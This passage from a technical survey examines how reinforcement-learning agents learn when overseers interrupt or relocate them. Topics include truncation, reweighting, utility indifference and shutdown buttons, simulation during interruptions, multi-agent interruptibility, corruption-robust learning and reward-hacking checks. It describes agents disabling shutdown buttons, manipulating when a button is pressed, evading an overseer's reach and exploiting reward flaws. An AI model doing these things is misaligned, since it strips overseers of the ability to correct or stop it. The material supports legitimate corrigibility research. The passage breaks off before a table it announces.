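In this example the operator's decision depends only on the agent's current state, which would have been harmless if the designer had skipped single steps instead of deleting the whole run. The agent made a genuine step from s₁ to s₃ before anybody intervened, but deleting the run discards that step because of what happened afterwards.

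Even an overseer who intervenes at random causes a bias here, because longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. If the overseer interrupts each step with probability 0.05, about 60 percent of 10-step runs finish uninterrupted, but only 8 percent of 50-step runs do. Suppose a route takes 10 steps half the time and 50 steps the other half. Its true average is 30 steps, but the average over uninterrupted runs is about 15.

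### Cutting the record at the jump

A less wasteful method keeps everything up to the jump. If the robot's own actions took it through k steps to a state s_k before somebody moved it, the learner uses the return

$$G=r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_k+\gamma^{k}V(s_k)$$

The estimate V(s_k) stands in for the rewards the robot would have collected if it had carried on. This is truncation.

Suppose the trained robot drives from cell 1 to cell 4, and somebody carries it back to cell 1 during its next step. The last state it reached unaided is cell 4, so the return for the first visit to cell 1 is 0.9³ × 0.9, or 0.656, which is correct. If the learner treats the interruption as a true end, the return is 0. If it ignores the interruption and keeps adding up rewards until the robot docks, the return is 0.43. A learner with eligibility traces would also have to clear them at the interruption.

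Researchers usually stop a simulated robot after a fixed number of steps and put it back at a starting position, which amounts to an announced move. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) found that many learners wrongly treat such a stop as the end of the task. The paper proposes bootstrapping from the last state instead, and notes that this is valid for any early ending that the environment didn't cause.

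One of their experiments uses a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in another. Each move costs 1, γ is 0.99, and every run stops after three steps. Away from the goals, the usual Q-learner treats a third of its moves as final, which has the effect of lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.66. By their formula, its estimate for a cell falls from 49 next to the larger reward to about 31 two moves away and 12 four moves away. The estimate next to the smaller reward is 19, so the agent heads for whichever goal is closer. If the agent bootstraps at the time limit, its estimate four moves from the larger reward is still about 45, and it learns to go for that reward even though no training run lasts longer than three steps.

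Pardo and colleagues found the same benefit with neural networks. They trained PPO on a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop forward. The robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, when PPO used bootstrapping and training runs of only 200 steps. In another task, the agent controlled a ball that pushed a cube to one target after another. Training runs lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and the tests lasted 1,000. The version with bootstrapping reached far more targets than standard PPO.

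Pardo and colleagues also repeated an experiment from *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, in which Q-learning on a grid got much worse as its memory grew. When the agent bootstrapped at the time limit, memory size hardly mattered. They explain that the frequency of time-outs changes as the agent's behaviour improves, so old records with false endings go out of date.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard software library for reinforcement learning that makes this distinction, with separate signals for a true end (termination) and for truncation. In the paper's example, a racing car whose run terminates after the last lap may cross the line in a way that would make it crash a moment later. If the run is truncated instead, the car learns to drive as if the race continued.

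Gymnasium's truncation signal is for time limits, but a designer could also use it to log a relocation. The designer would truncate the run at the move and start a new one where somebody put the robot down. The program must then bootstrap from the last state before the move. If it mistakenly uses the first state of the new run, it records the false jump that truncation should have removed.

Cutting avoids the bias that deletion has in Armstrong's example, because it keeps the step from s₁ to s₃. But it needs a good estimate for s₃. If the operator interrupts every visit to s₃ and its initial estimate is 1, the agent values s₁ at 0.78 with γ = 0.9, even more than the 0.67 that deletion produced. Pardo and colleagues warn that their method needs reliable predictions, and recommend varying the starting positions so that the agent explores enough. An overseer who puts the robot down in many places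 already provides some of that variety.

Their paper also offers an approach to scheduled interventions, which Orseau and Armstrong had left open. When the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues include the remaining time in the agent's state. In their simplest example, the agent can jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every step. It does best never to jump if it doesn't know how much time remains, but if it does know, it can wait and jump at the last moment. A robot that knows when somebody will fetch it could prepare in the same way, but it would then be learning disturbed values.

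### Reweighting the runs that remain

Deletion leaves a biased sample of runs. The standard statistical correction is to give the underrepresented cases more weight. If the operator in Armstrong's example interrupts nine of every ten visits to s₃, each uninterrupted visit should count ten times. The estimate for a then returns to γ/3.

For relocations in general, the learner drops every run that contains one and multiplies the weight of each remaining run by 1/(1 − p) for every step, where p is the probability of a relocation at that step. The learner must know p, and p must be below 1, so on the ledge the overseer would have to let the robot fall now and then. Long runs also need large weights. With p = 0.2 at every step, only 1.2 percent of 20-step runs remain, and each has its weight multiplied by about 87.

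Armstrong, in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, analyses the version for forced actions. The agent wants to know the value of its own policy π, but because of the interruptions it acts by a different policy ρ. It gives the return after each visit to a state-action pair the weight

$$w=\prod_{k}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\rho(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

where the product covers all later steps of the run. If ρ stays the same, the weighted average converges to the correct value. Armstrong asks what happens if the interruptions become more and more reliable, as they do in the scheme for safe interruptibility.

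In the counterexample, the agent reaches a state where it gets −1 for action a and −3 for action b. Its own policy picks each half the time, so the correct value is −2. In run n, an operator forces b with probability θₙ = 1 − 1/(n log n), so a happens with probability 1/(2n log n). These probabilities add up to infinity, so a occurs infinitely often, as does b, but the estimate still does not converge to −2.

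The rare runs cause trouble because their weights are huge. Suppose *a* first appears in run 1,000. That run has a weight of about 6,900, while the 999 earlier runs have a combined weight of about 500. If the learner divides by the sum of the weights, its estimate jumps from −3 to about −1.1. If it divides by the number of runs, the estimate jumps from −1.5 to −8.4. The learner then has to wait a very long time for the next such run. It can expect to see *a* about 1.7 times in the first million runs, and only about 0.2 more times in the next 999 million.

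Armstrong proves that both ways of averaging converge if the agent's own policy reaches every state-action pair and θ either stays below some fixed number less than 1 or rises as slowly as 1 − 1/log n. On the 1 − 1/log n schedule, action a happens about once in 14 runs around run 1,000, and each such run has a weight of about 7, so no single run can dominate the average.

Even where the average converges, it can be extremely noisy. Armstrong describes a loop in which the agent can collect a reward repeatedly. If the operator allows the action needed to stay in the loop with probability q, each pass multiplies the weight by 1/q. The variance of a single run's weighted reward is infinite if q is no larger than the probability that the environment lets the loop continue.

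The proof also assumes that the operator decides independently in each state. Suppose the agent can take a long route through two states, each with a reward of 1, or a shorter route through only one of them. In every run, the operator interrupts in exactly one of the two states. The long route is worth 2, but the agent never gets through both states in the same run, so it never sees a total of 2, and no weight can correct for the missing runs. Such an operator would therefore defeat this method, even if it interrupted in each state only half the time.

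### Paying the agent for the move

Instead of removing the relocation from the data, a designer can change the reward so that the relocation has no effect. Suppose an action earns r and would have led from s to s′, but somebody puts the agent in u. The payment c should restore the temporal-difference error that the agent would have had without the move:

$$r+c+\gamma V(u)-V(s)=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

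Solving for c gives

$$c=\gamma\,\big[\,V(s')-V(u)\,\big]$$

When somebody carries the trained robot from cell 4 to cell 1 instead of cell 5, the compensating reward is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6561), or about 0.31, and V(4) stays at 0.9. For the forward jump from cell 1 to cell 5, the compensating reward is −0.24, which cancels the value gained from being moved. Q-learning uses the highest action value in each state in place of V.

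The designer must know s′ to set the compensating reward. If the action has several possible results, the designer needs the average of V over them, weighted by the environment's probabilities. Suppose the robot's wheels slip one time in five and leave it in cell 4, which lowers that cell's correct value to 0.878. If the overseer relocates the robot on half its attempts and always sets the reward as if the robot had been about to reach cell 5, V(4) settles at 0.890. A designer who knows s′ could instead record it in place of u, and one-step learning would give the same result.

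The compensating reward also works only if it is calculated from the learner's own current estimates. V(u) then cancels exactly, however wrong it is, and the learner makes the same update it would have made without the move. With anyone else's estimates, V(u) doesn't cancel. For example, if an untrained robot estimates 0 for every cell and the overseer gives it a compensating reward of 0.31, V(4) rises to 0.155 (with α = 0.5), although an ordinary step to cell 5 would have left it at 0. Compensating rewards stored in a replay memory go wrong in the opposite way. A reward of 0, calculated when all estimates were 0, no longer offsets the jump once the robot has learned that cell 5 is worth more than cell 1.

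The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong imagined a person guarding a powerful AI with a finger on a detonator. An AI that cares about the explosion has a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong's solution is to change the AI's utility, its measure of how good an outcome is. If the explosion happens, he subtracts the utility the AI would expect given the explosion and adds the utility it would have expected without one. Before any explosion, the AI then makes the same decisions however likely an explosion is. Replacing the explosion with a relocation gives the payment above, with −γV(u) and +γV(s′) as the two corrections.

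Armstrong recommends triggering the event with something truly random, such as a quantum measurement. One reason is that if the AI worked out that the event was certain, the correction would require its expected utility in a situation with probability zero. Skipping leaves a gap for a similar reason, since an agent that is always moved has no experience of what would have happened otherwise.

A later post, *indifference and compensatory rewards*, puts this into a general formula. If an outside change switches an agent from reward R₀ and policy π₀ to reward R₁ and policy π₁, the payment is V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁), by the agent's own valuation. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, work out what this means for learning under forced actions. When an operator forces a′ in place of the action a that Sarsa would have chosen in the next state s′,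 they add this correction to the updated estimate:

$$\alpha\gamma\,\big[\,Q(s',a)-Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state task, this correction equals an extra reward of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 once the estimates are right. It raises Sarsa's estimate for the first action from 1.5 to the correct 2. For Q-learning the correction is zero, but relocating the agent changes the state in Q-learning's target, so Q-learning then needs an extra reward too.

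Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tested the idea on an agent with a shutdown button. The agent first takes an action a₁, then sees whether somebody presses the button, and then acts again. It maximises the normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button. Otherwise it maximises a shutdown utility U_S plus the payment

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}\big[U_N\mid \text{not pressed};a_1\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[U_S\mid \text{pressed};a_1\big]$$

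They prove that this agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it won't give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely. But they find two serious flaws.

The agent can gain by controlling when the button gets pressed. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The compensation for a press then gives it 10 on tails as well.

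An overseer can cause the same error on the ledge even if the robot isn't scheming. Suppose the overseer catches 90 percent of the falls and rewards the robot for each catch with the average of its uninterrupted attempts. That average is 0.88, so the robot values the ledge at 0.88, as it did with skipping. To avoid the error, the overseer would have to base the reward on what was about to happen, penalizing the robot at each rescue as if it had fallen. Soares and colleagues suggest that reasoning about what would have happened, instead of averaging over the cases without a press, might fix their version of the problem.

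The other flaw seems harder to fix. A fully compensated agent has no reason to preserve the overseer's ability to intervene. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent writes control software for heavy construction machinery and won't spend any effort to make the machines obey a shutdown command. A robot that gets full compensation for every relocation would take a shortcut through a pipe where nobody can reach it, even if this saved only one step. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the compensation is just as fragile, since an agent would expect to lose nothing by deleting it.

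A compensating reward with the wrong baseline doesn't even make the agent indifferent. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent the value it would expect once it has reached the state with the button. The agent may still have an incentive to avoid that state. The paper suggests instead giving the agent the value it would expect if it avoided shutdown.

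### Hiding the move

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison proposed moving the learner into a simulation during an interruption, partly because they considered the right compensating reward too hard to compute. If the reward is too small, the agent still has a reason to disable the button, and if it is too large, the agent has a reason to seek interruptions.

In a simulated test, an agent earns 10 for every step it spends in one cell and loses 1 for every step elsewhere. A simulated human presses a button 50 times per 1,000-step run, and each press steers the agent away from that cell.

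| Condition | Total reward | Does it disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation with a gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation with an immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The 9,967 in the fourth row includes simulated reward. The physical agent spent 263 of its 1,000 steps away from its cell, so the method protects the estimates but doesn't recover the lost work.

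The last two rows differ because of what happens when the simulation ends. The learner jumps from its simulated cell to wherever the operator left the physical robot, so the return is itself a relocation. If the learner records this jump as an ordinary step, it lowers its estimate for the rewarding cell, which is the mistake the simulation should have prevented. Riedl and Harrison found that this can matter. When they moved the button and set the reward elsewhere to 0, the agent with an immediate return disabled the button every time.

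Their gradual return avoids this jump. The learner stays in the simulation while the copy that controls the physical robot follows the existing policy, and it returns only when the copy reaches a state with the highest immediate reward the agent has ever received. In the test, only one cell gives that reward, so the learner returns to the cell that, in the simulation, it had never left, and the jump disappears.

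In a richer task, two states with the same immediate reward could have quite different values, and a jump between them would still harm the estimates. The designer could also have the learner cut its record when it returns, which would remove the jump without waiting.

The method has other limits, most of which Riedl and Harrison acknowledge. The agent may learn to avoid the button if the task is harder in the simulation than in reality, or to seek it if the task is easier. The policy must already be good enough to bring the robot back by itself. An agent that can inspect and rewrite its own code could undo the arrangement. Riedl and Harrison also have no proof that the method always works.

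### Several agents learning together

When several agents learn in the same environment, it isn't enough to signal the interruption to the agent that was interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car learns to tailgate, because the penalty for tailgating is smaller than what it loses from the delays. Nobody interrupted Bob's car, yet it has learned from the interruptions and made it impossible for Adam to brake when he needs to.

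Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't carry over to this setting because it compares the agent's behaviour with the best possible policy. With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and their learning may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by how the estimates change at each step. It has two conditions:

1. For some sequence of θ that approaches 1, the agents still try every joint action in every state infinitely often.
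2. Given the current estimates, the state and the action, the probabilities for each agent's next estimates don't depend on θ.

The exploration condition is harder to meet as the number of agents grows, because the proof counts only the steps on which all of them escape interruption and explore at once. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t still meet it. But with constants of 1 and two actions per agent, the guaranteed rate after a million steps is about one random try of a given action in 380 visits for a single agent, and one random try of a given pair of actions in 146,000 visits for two agents. These rates assume that an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, so real systems could explore faster.

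Whether the second condition holds depends on what the agents can see. Q-learning satisfies it if each agent observes all the others' actions and learns a value for every combination of actions, because the combination determines the probabilities of the next state and the reward, whoever chose the actions. Ordinary Sarsa still fails the condition, as it does with a single agent.

Agents that see only their own actions can fail even with Q-learning. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both get a reward of 1 if their choices match. An operator tends to force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent already prefers 1 and explores with probability ε. When the first agent plays 0, it gets the reward with probability

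$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-\theta)$$

With ε = 0.1, this is 5 percent without interruptions and 0.5 percent when θ is 0.9. The first agent can't tell why its reward has become rarer, so the operator's interruptions of the other agent change its estimate for playing 0.

El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signaling every agent whenever any agent is interrupted, so that they all skip learning from that step. They prove that independent Q-learners then satisfy both conditions. If two robots carry a table and an operator stops one of them, the other also discards its record of pushing without moving the table. In large groups, this method discards a lot of data. If an operator interrupts each of ten agents independently on a tenth of the steps, only 35 percent of the steps remain.

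The proof assumes, as skipping does for a single agent, that interruptions don't depend on how the step was about to turn out. Adam may brake because of his speed or Bob's distance, which are part of the state. If he brakes only when he sees that a particular manoeuvre is about to go wrong, the shared signal removes the bad outcomes from both cars' records.

Unlike a forced action, relocation can leave a robot's partner working alone long after the signal has ended, for example if somebody carries the robot to another room. That does no harm if the partner's state includes the other robot's location, as El Mhamdi and colleagues assume. Otherwise, the partner would have to discard its steps until the other robot came back.

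Their definition also doesn't determine which behaviour the group ends up with. In the matching game, both agents do equally well whether they settle on 0 or 1. Interruptions affect how often the agents update each estimate, which can tip the group toward one of these choices even if every update is unbiased.

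## What can be guaranteed if the agent is not told which steps were interventions?

If nobody tells the corridor robot about the moves, it has only its records, and two different worlds can produce the same records. In one, the floor in cell 4 is slippery, and one time in ten the robot slides back to cell 1 when it tries to drive right. In the other, the floor is dry, but one time in ten an operator carries the robot from cell 4 to cell 1. Every record, including "cell 4, right, reward 0, cell 1", is equally common in both worlds.

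The undisturbed values differ between the two worlds. Cell 4 is worth about 0.867 in the slippery world, because the slide is part of the task, and 0.9 in the dry one, because the operator is not part of the task. A learner that receives the same data in both worlds produces the same estimates, so its estimate for cell 4 is off by at least 0.016 in one of them, however much data it has. If cell 4 also had a side exit that ended the run with a reward of 0.88, the robot should take it on the slippery floor and drive past it on the dry one, but no learner could make the right choice in both worlds.

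Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, prove a general version. Their adversary can replace any rewards and next states in up to a fraction ε of the runs (ε is not the exploration rate here). For every learning method, there is then a task where it fails, with probability at least 1/4, to find a policy within ε/(2(1−γ)) of the best one. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this gap is 0.5, in tasks where the total return is at most 10. The proof uses two tasks, chosen so that no single policy does well in both, and an adversary that makes one look like the other.

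To do better, a learner needs information that isn't in its records. Most of the research assumes either that the interference affects a small fixed share of the data or that its total amount is limited. If the share is small, the learner still can't tell which world it is in, but there is a limit to how far apart the two worlds can be. If the total is limited, the learner can eventually tell, because the operator's interference must nearly stop at some point and so can't explain a slide that continues at the same rate for years. The strongest assumption is that the learner can recognise the false records, in which case it can treat them like announced ones.

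### False rewards

The best-developed results are about rewards. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* by Maity and Mitra, for example, an adversary arbitrarily falsifies a share ε of the rewards (less than half). Ordinary learning does not protect against this. Maity and Mitra (2025) show in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* that such an adversary can make the estimates from temporal-difference learning converge to any values. In the corridor, the step from cell 5 into the dock gives a reward of 1. If the adversary changes one in a hundred of these rewards to −99, their average is 0, and so is the learned value of cell 5.

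Their robust Q-learner stores all the rewards it has received for each state and action and computes a trimmed mean. It splits the rewards into two halves, uses one half to set a lower and an upper cutoff, and averages the rewards in the other half that lie between them. A trimmed mean can still be badly wrong by chance, especially early on, so the learner replaces any mean that exceeds a threshold with 0. The threshold is 0 for an initial period, then tightens as data accumulate. The rest is the usual Q-learning update, with the trimmed mean in place of the latest reward.

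After T steps, with high probability, the largest error in the table is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

if the task stays the same and we ignore logarithms. The 1/√T is the ordinary error from limited data, and it fades. The √ε remains however long the agent learns, and Maity and Mitra prove that no method can avoid it, again with two tasks that look identical to the learner.

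Two simple tasks show where the square root comes from. In the first, an action always pays 0, but an adversary replaces one reward in a hundred with 10, so ε is 0.01. In the second, the action really does pay 10 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. The action's true average reward is 0 in the first task and 0.1, the square root of ε, in the second. If the agent can repeat the action forever and γ is 0.9, the action is worth 0 in the first task and 1 in the second.

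The square root disappears if the true rewards aren't random. Most of the records for each action then show the same correct number, and Maity and Mitra point out that the median recovers it exactly. But a designer has to be sure that the true rewards aren't random. On the ledge from the previous section, the average reward is 0 but the median is 1, so a robot that relied on the median would learn to ignore its falls.

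### False next states

Neither of these papers covers relocation, because in both the learner always sees the true next state. Their method doesn't automatically extend to false next states. The average reward for an action is fixed, so the learner can pool every reward it has received for that action. A next state enters the update through its estimated value, which changes as the robot learns and may already contain errors from earlier false records. A false next state can also have an ordinary value, as cell 1 does, so there is nothing obvious to trim.

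In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, Maity and Mitra (2026) deal with the moving target by learning in batches. The learner freezes its table while it collects a long batch of records. It then looks up the value of every recorded next state in the frozen table, computes robust averages and updates the table once. While the table is frozen, the next-state values for an action are samples of one fixed quantity, just as rewards are. The number of updates grows only as log T. The error is again on the order of 1/√T, plus a term that grows with the share of false records.

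In this model, somebody falsifies what the robot observes but doesn't move it. Actually moving the robot would produce the same record, so a single Q-learning update would be the same. But moving it would also change which states it visits next, whereas the proof assumes that every step starts in a state drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

The result also offers less to a designer whose only problem is relocation, because the robust method is valuable mainly against false rewards, which can be of any size. Values have known limits, so the learner can keep the error proportional to ε by clipping each value to the permitted range before averaging. The value of a false next state is normally within that range already, so clipping leaves it in the average. Even with an unpredictable overseer, ordinary Q-learning already has an error at most proportional to the share of relocations.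 The two corridor worlds suggest that no method can improve on proportional error without further assumptions. Their values for cell 4 differ by 0.033 if the slide or the operator acts one time in ten, and by 0.003 if it acts one time in a hundred.

In a corridor where nothing is random, the robot can do better by assuming that each action always leads to the next state recorded most often for it. If somebody relocates the robot on a fifth of its attempts to drive right in cell 4, the chance that most of 25 records of that move are false is about 1 in 2,700. Otherwise, the values come out exactly right. On a slippery floor, the same rule would make the robot ignore real slides.

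Zhang and colleagues also prove a positive result for natural policy gradient, which doesn't bootstrap. It adjusts the policy directly and can estimate an action's value from the return of a separate run. If the false rewards are bounded, it finds a policy within the order of √ε of the best, even though the adversary may also replace next states. If they are unbounded, a version that filters its data gets within the order of ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.01, these are 0.1 and 0.32, before constants. The filtered version can be run without knowing ε, whereas the robust Q-learners require at least an upper limit on it. The proof assumes that the agent can return to the start at any time and that the action values are a linear function of known features.

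### A limited total amount of interference

Another line of research measures regret, the total reward a learner loses over T runs compared with the best policy. If regret grows only as √T, the average loss per run goes to zero as T increases. In these papers the adversary changes where the agent actually goes, so the results cover real relocations.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first such guarantee for an agent that sees only the results of its own actions. Before each run, an adversary sees the agent's policy and can then choose arbitrary rewards and transitions for that run. It does this in C runs, and the agent is not told which runs these are or how many there are. The adversary may corrupt the first C runs, which can permanently mislead standard algorithms that do most of their exploring early.

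One remedy is to run several learners side by side, each using a smaller sample of the runs than the one before. If the adversary corrupted 100 runs, a learner that uses about one run in 128 will see fewer than one of them on average. It learns slowly, but it can rule out actions that look good to the faster learners only because of corrupted data. The learners also take turns within a run, because a slower learner can't correct a faster one's errors about states that the slower one never visits.

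The regret of this method grows as (1+C)√T + C². Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound in which corruption adds to the √T term instead of multiplying it. They also measured how much the adversary changes the rewards and transitions, instead of only counting the corrupted runs. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reached √T + C, which matches the known lower bound, by running algorithms that assume different amounts of corruption and choosing among them as the data come in. The table gives the three bounds for a million runs with a reward of at most 1 each, leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for the size of the task.

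| Bound on regret | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues: (1+C)√T + C² | 11,100 | 111,000 | 2,001,000 |
| Chen and colleagues: √T + C² | 1,100 | 11,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Wei and colleagues: √T + C | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

An agent can't lose more than a million in a million runs, so the two largest entries rule nothing out. At C = 1,000 only the last bound is still useful, and it limits the loss to 0.002 per run.

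Some loss for each unit of corruption is unavoidable. The proof in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) uses a task in which one of d actions is best and the adversary hides which one. The agent then tries the best action only about once in d attempts, so the adversary's budget of C can last about dC/2 visits.

All three bounds are useful only if C grows more slowly than T. If an overseer interferes at a constant rate, C grows in proportion to T, and the guaranteed loss per run no longer goes to zero. Ordinary Q-learning similarly requires relocations to fade out. Low regret is also weak evidence that the robot's estimates are accurate for places it seldom visits, since errors there hardly affect its reward.

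*No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) also gives a √T + C guarantee, even if the rewards change arbitrarily from run to run. But the guarantee compares the agent with the best fixed policy for the worlds it actually faced, interference included. The corruption C measures how far the transition probabilities in each run are from whichever fixed set of probabilities fits all the runs best. By this measure, an operator who carries the robot from cell 4 to cell 1 one time in ten throughout training causes no corruption, because one fixed set of probabilities can include that move, as if the floor were slippery, and fit every run perfectly. An agent that meets the guarantee then behaves in a way that suits the disturbed values.

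No useful guarantee is possible if the adversary can change all transitions in every run without limit. For T runs of L steps each, Jin and colleagues cite a lower bound on regret on the order of √(2^L·T) or T, whichever is smaller. With 20 steps per run, regret can therefore grow in proportion to T for about the first million runs.

Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, consider an overseer who interferes in every run, but only at a few fixed steps. Bounds based on total corruption fail here, because even one disturbed step per run makes C proportional to T. The proposed algorithm tracks what happened at the vulnerable steps. Given where the robot ended up after such a step, the probabilities for the following ordinary steps are the same in every run. Regret then grows as √T again, however extreme the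 interference.

The regret bound grows quickly with the number of vulnerable steps. With 100 states and 4 actions, each additional vulnerable step multiplies the bound's main term by 200, or by 20 if the vulnerable steps are consecutive. If the agent doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, its regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T, where T is the number of runs. For a million runs, that factor is 10,000 instead of 1,000. As in Jin and colleagues' work, regret is measured against the best policy under the interference, so this result doesn't recover undisturbed values either.

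### Checking a step before learning from it

A learner can also try to recognise harmful records by how training on them would change its policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes such a check against reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward through a flaw in the reward signal instead of doing its task. When a new step arrives, the program makes two copies of the learner. It trains one on the stored steps and the other, for equally long, on the same steps plus the new one. It then simulates both resulting policies and scores each using the agent's current estimates, adding the predicted rewards over a number of steps to the discounted value at the end. If the copy trained on the new step scores lower, the program discards the step and resets the environment.

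The method relies on initial steps that are free of hacking. These steps provide the outside information that is needed according to the identical-data argument. In one grid task, the agent should push a box upward but can collect a false reward of 5 by repeatedly moving it down. Without these initial steps, the method did no better than an ordinary learner. After 300 training steps on hacking-free data, it avoided the false reward in every training run.

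Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid tasks and on three simulated robots, with ten training runs each. One robot, an arm meant to reach for a target, could earn an extra 50 in reward by holding still in a small region that acted as a hidden button. Ordinary learners exploited the flaws in the reward. Learners with the method's check performed comparably on the intended task to a learner trained on the correct reward, but their training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the simulated robots.

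Much of this success comes from the clean data. A simpler learner that kept its original reward predictions and accepted every step did as well as the learner with the correct reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in a grid task where a supervisor is sometimes absent, because its reward predictions were wrong there. Discarding every step with a surprising reward didn't work well either, because it also removed useful data.

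None of these tests involved relocation, and the check in its usual form would miss it. To save time, the program checks a step only if the reward differs from the prediction. The record "cell 4, right, reward 0, cell 1" contains the expected reward, so the program would store it unchecked. The designer could have the program check every step, which worked about equally well in the box task but takes longer.

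A full check could then prevent the lasting harm at the fork, where action a is worth 1.0 and action b is worth 0.8. If learning from a false step would make the robot switch to b, the old estimates score the new policy lower, and the program rejects the step. But a relocation that distorts the values without changing the policy would pass. Since each check compares the memory with and without a single step, repeated relocations could each pass and still change the policy through their combined effect.

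The simulation also needs a model of where actions lead. Opryshko and colleagues used the true environment in most tests, and a learned model worked in the box task. In a task where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the check worked only with a model that the illusion didn't affect. A model learned from relocated steps would have a similar problem, because it would treat the operator's relocations as results of the agent's own actions.

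The check is provably reliable if the scores are accurate. If no score is off by more than 1, the program rejects every step that would lower the true return by more than 2 and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2. But an agent that needs correcting is likely to have inaccurate scores. Suppose the operator no longer wants the robot at the fork to take a, and lowers the reward for a from 1.0 to 0. When the robot next takes a, the surprise triggers the check. A copy that learns from this step and switches to b scores 0.8, while a copy that keeps taking a still scores 1.0 by the old estimates. The program therefore discards the genuine learning step, and it will discard the next one for the same reason.

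The guarantee doesn't prevent this mistake. The score for a is now off by 1.0, so the guarantee covers only improvements of more than 2.0, and switching to b would gain only 0.8. Opryshko and colleagues warn that poor initial estimates can entrench bad preferences, and they suspect that the check rejected some legitimate steps on one of the simulated robots. An overseer could mark genuine corrections so that they bypass the check, but the agent would then need a reliable way to verify the mark.

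## Does it matter where the agent is put when a neural network stores the values?

The guarantees for skipping or cutting the record at an announced move mostly apply to values stored in a table, where such a move changes only how often the robot visits each cell. In Q-learning, visit frequency affects how fast the estimates converge but not the values they converge to.

A robot that sees through a camera has too many states to list in a table, so it computes its estimates with a function, usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. All states share these parameters, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. The final estimates therefore also depend on how often the robot visits each state.

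Suppose the corridor robot has to use a single number θ for cells 4 and 5, whose correct values are 0.9 and 1. Steps from cell 5 pull θ toward 1, and steps from cell 4 pull it toward 0.9θ. If a share w of the updates comes from cell 4, θ settles at

$$\theta=\frac{1-w}{1-0.9\,w}$$

When nobody interferes, w is one half and θ is 0.909. If an overseer carries the robot from cell 5 back to cell 4 four times in every run, always between steps so that every record is true, the robot makes five steps from cell 4 for each step from cell 5. θ then settles at 0.667, below the correct value of either cell. A table would learn exactly 0.9 and 1 from the same records.

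### True records, growing error

With a different kind of sharing, the estimates can grow without limit. In an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, state A has the estimate θ and state B the estimate 2θ. A leads to B, and all rewards are 0, so both states are worth 0 and θ = 0 is exactly right. After a step from A, temporal-difference learning makes the update

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,[\,0+\gamma\cdot 2\theta-\theta\,]=\big[1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\big]\,\theta$$

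With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this multiplies θ by 1.08. After 100 such updates, θ is about 2,200 times its starting value. Each update raises A's estimate toward B's but raises B's by twice as much, so the gap widens. A smaller step size only slows the growth.

Many deep learners compute their targets from a target network, a copy of the network held fixed for a while, but this doesn't stop θ from growing here. *TD Convergence* (2023) analyses the same example for a learner that fits each fixed target exactly before computing the next one. If it learns only from A, θ grows by a factor of 2γ, or 1.8, per round.

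Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015) explain in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* that ordinary experience prevents this growth. An agent that enters B must also leave it, and if the reward predicted by B's high estimate doesn't come, the next update lowers θ. If B leads back to itself, for example, each step from B multiplies θ by 0.96.

An operator can prevent those corrective steps. Suppose the operator carries the robot back to A whenever it reaches B, and announces each move. The robot correctly ends its record and starts a new one in A. Every record is "A, reward 0, B", which is true, but θ grows by 8 percent per step. The table shows what happens if the operator intervenes less often and θ starts at 10.

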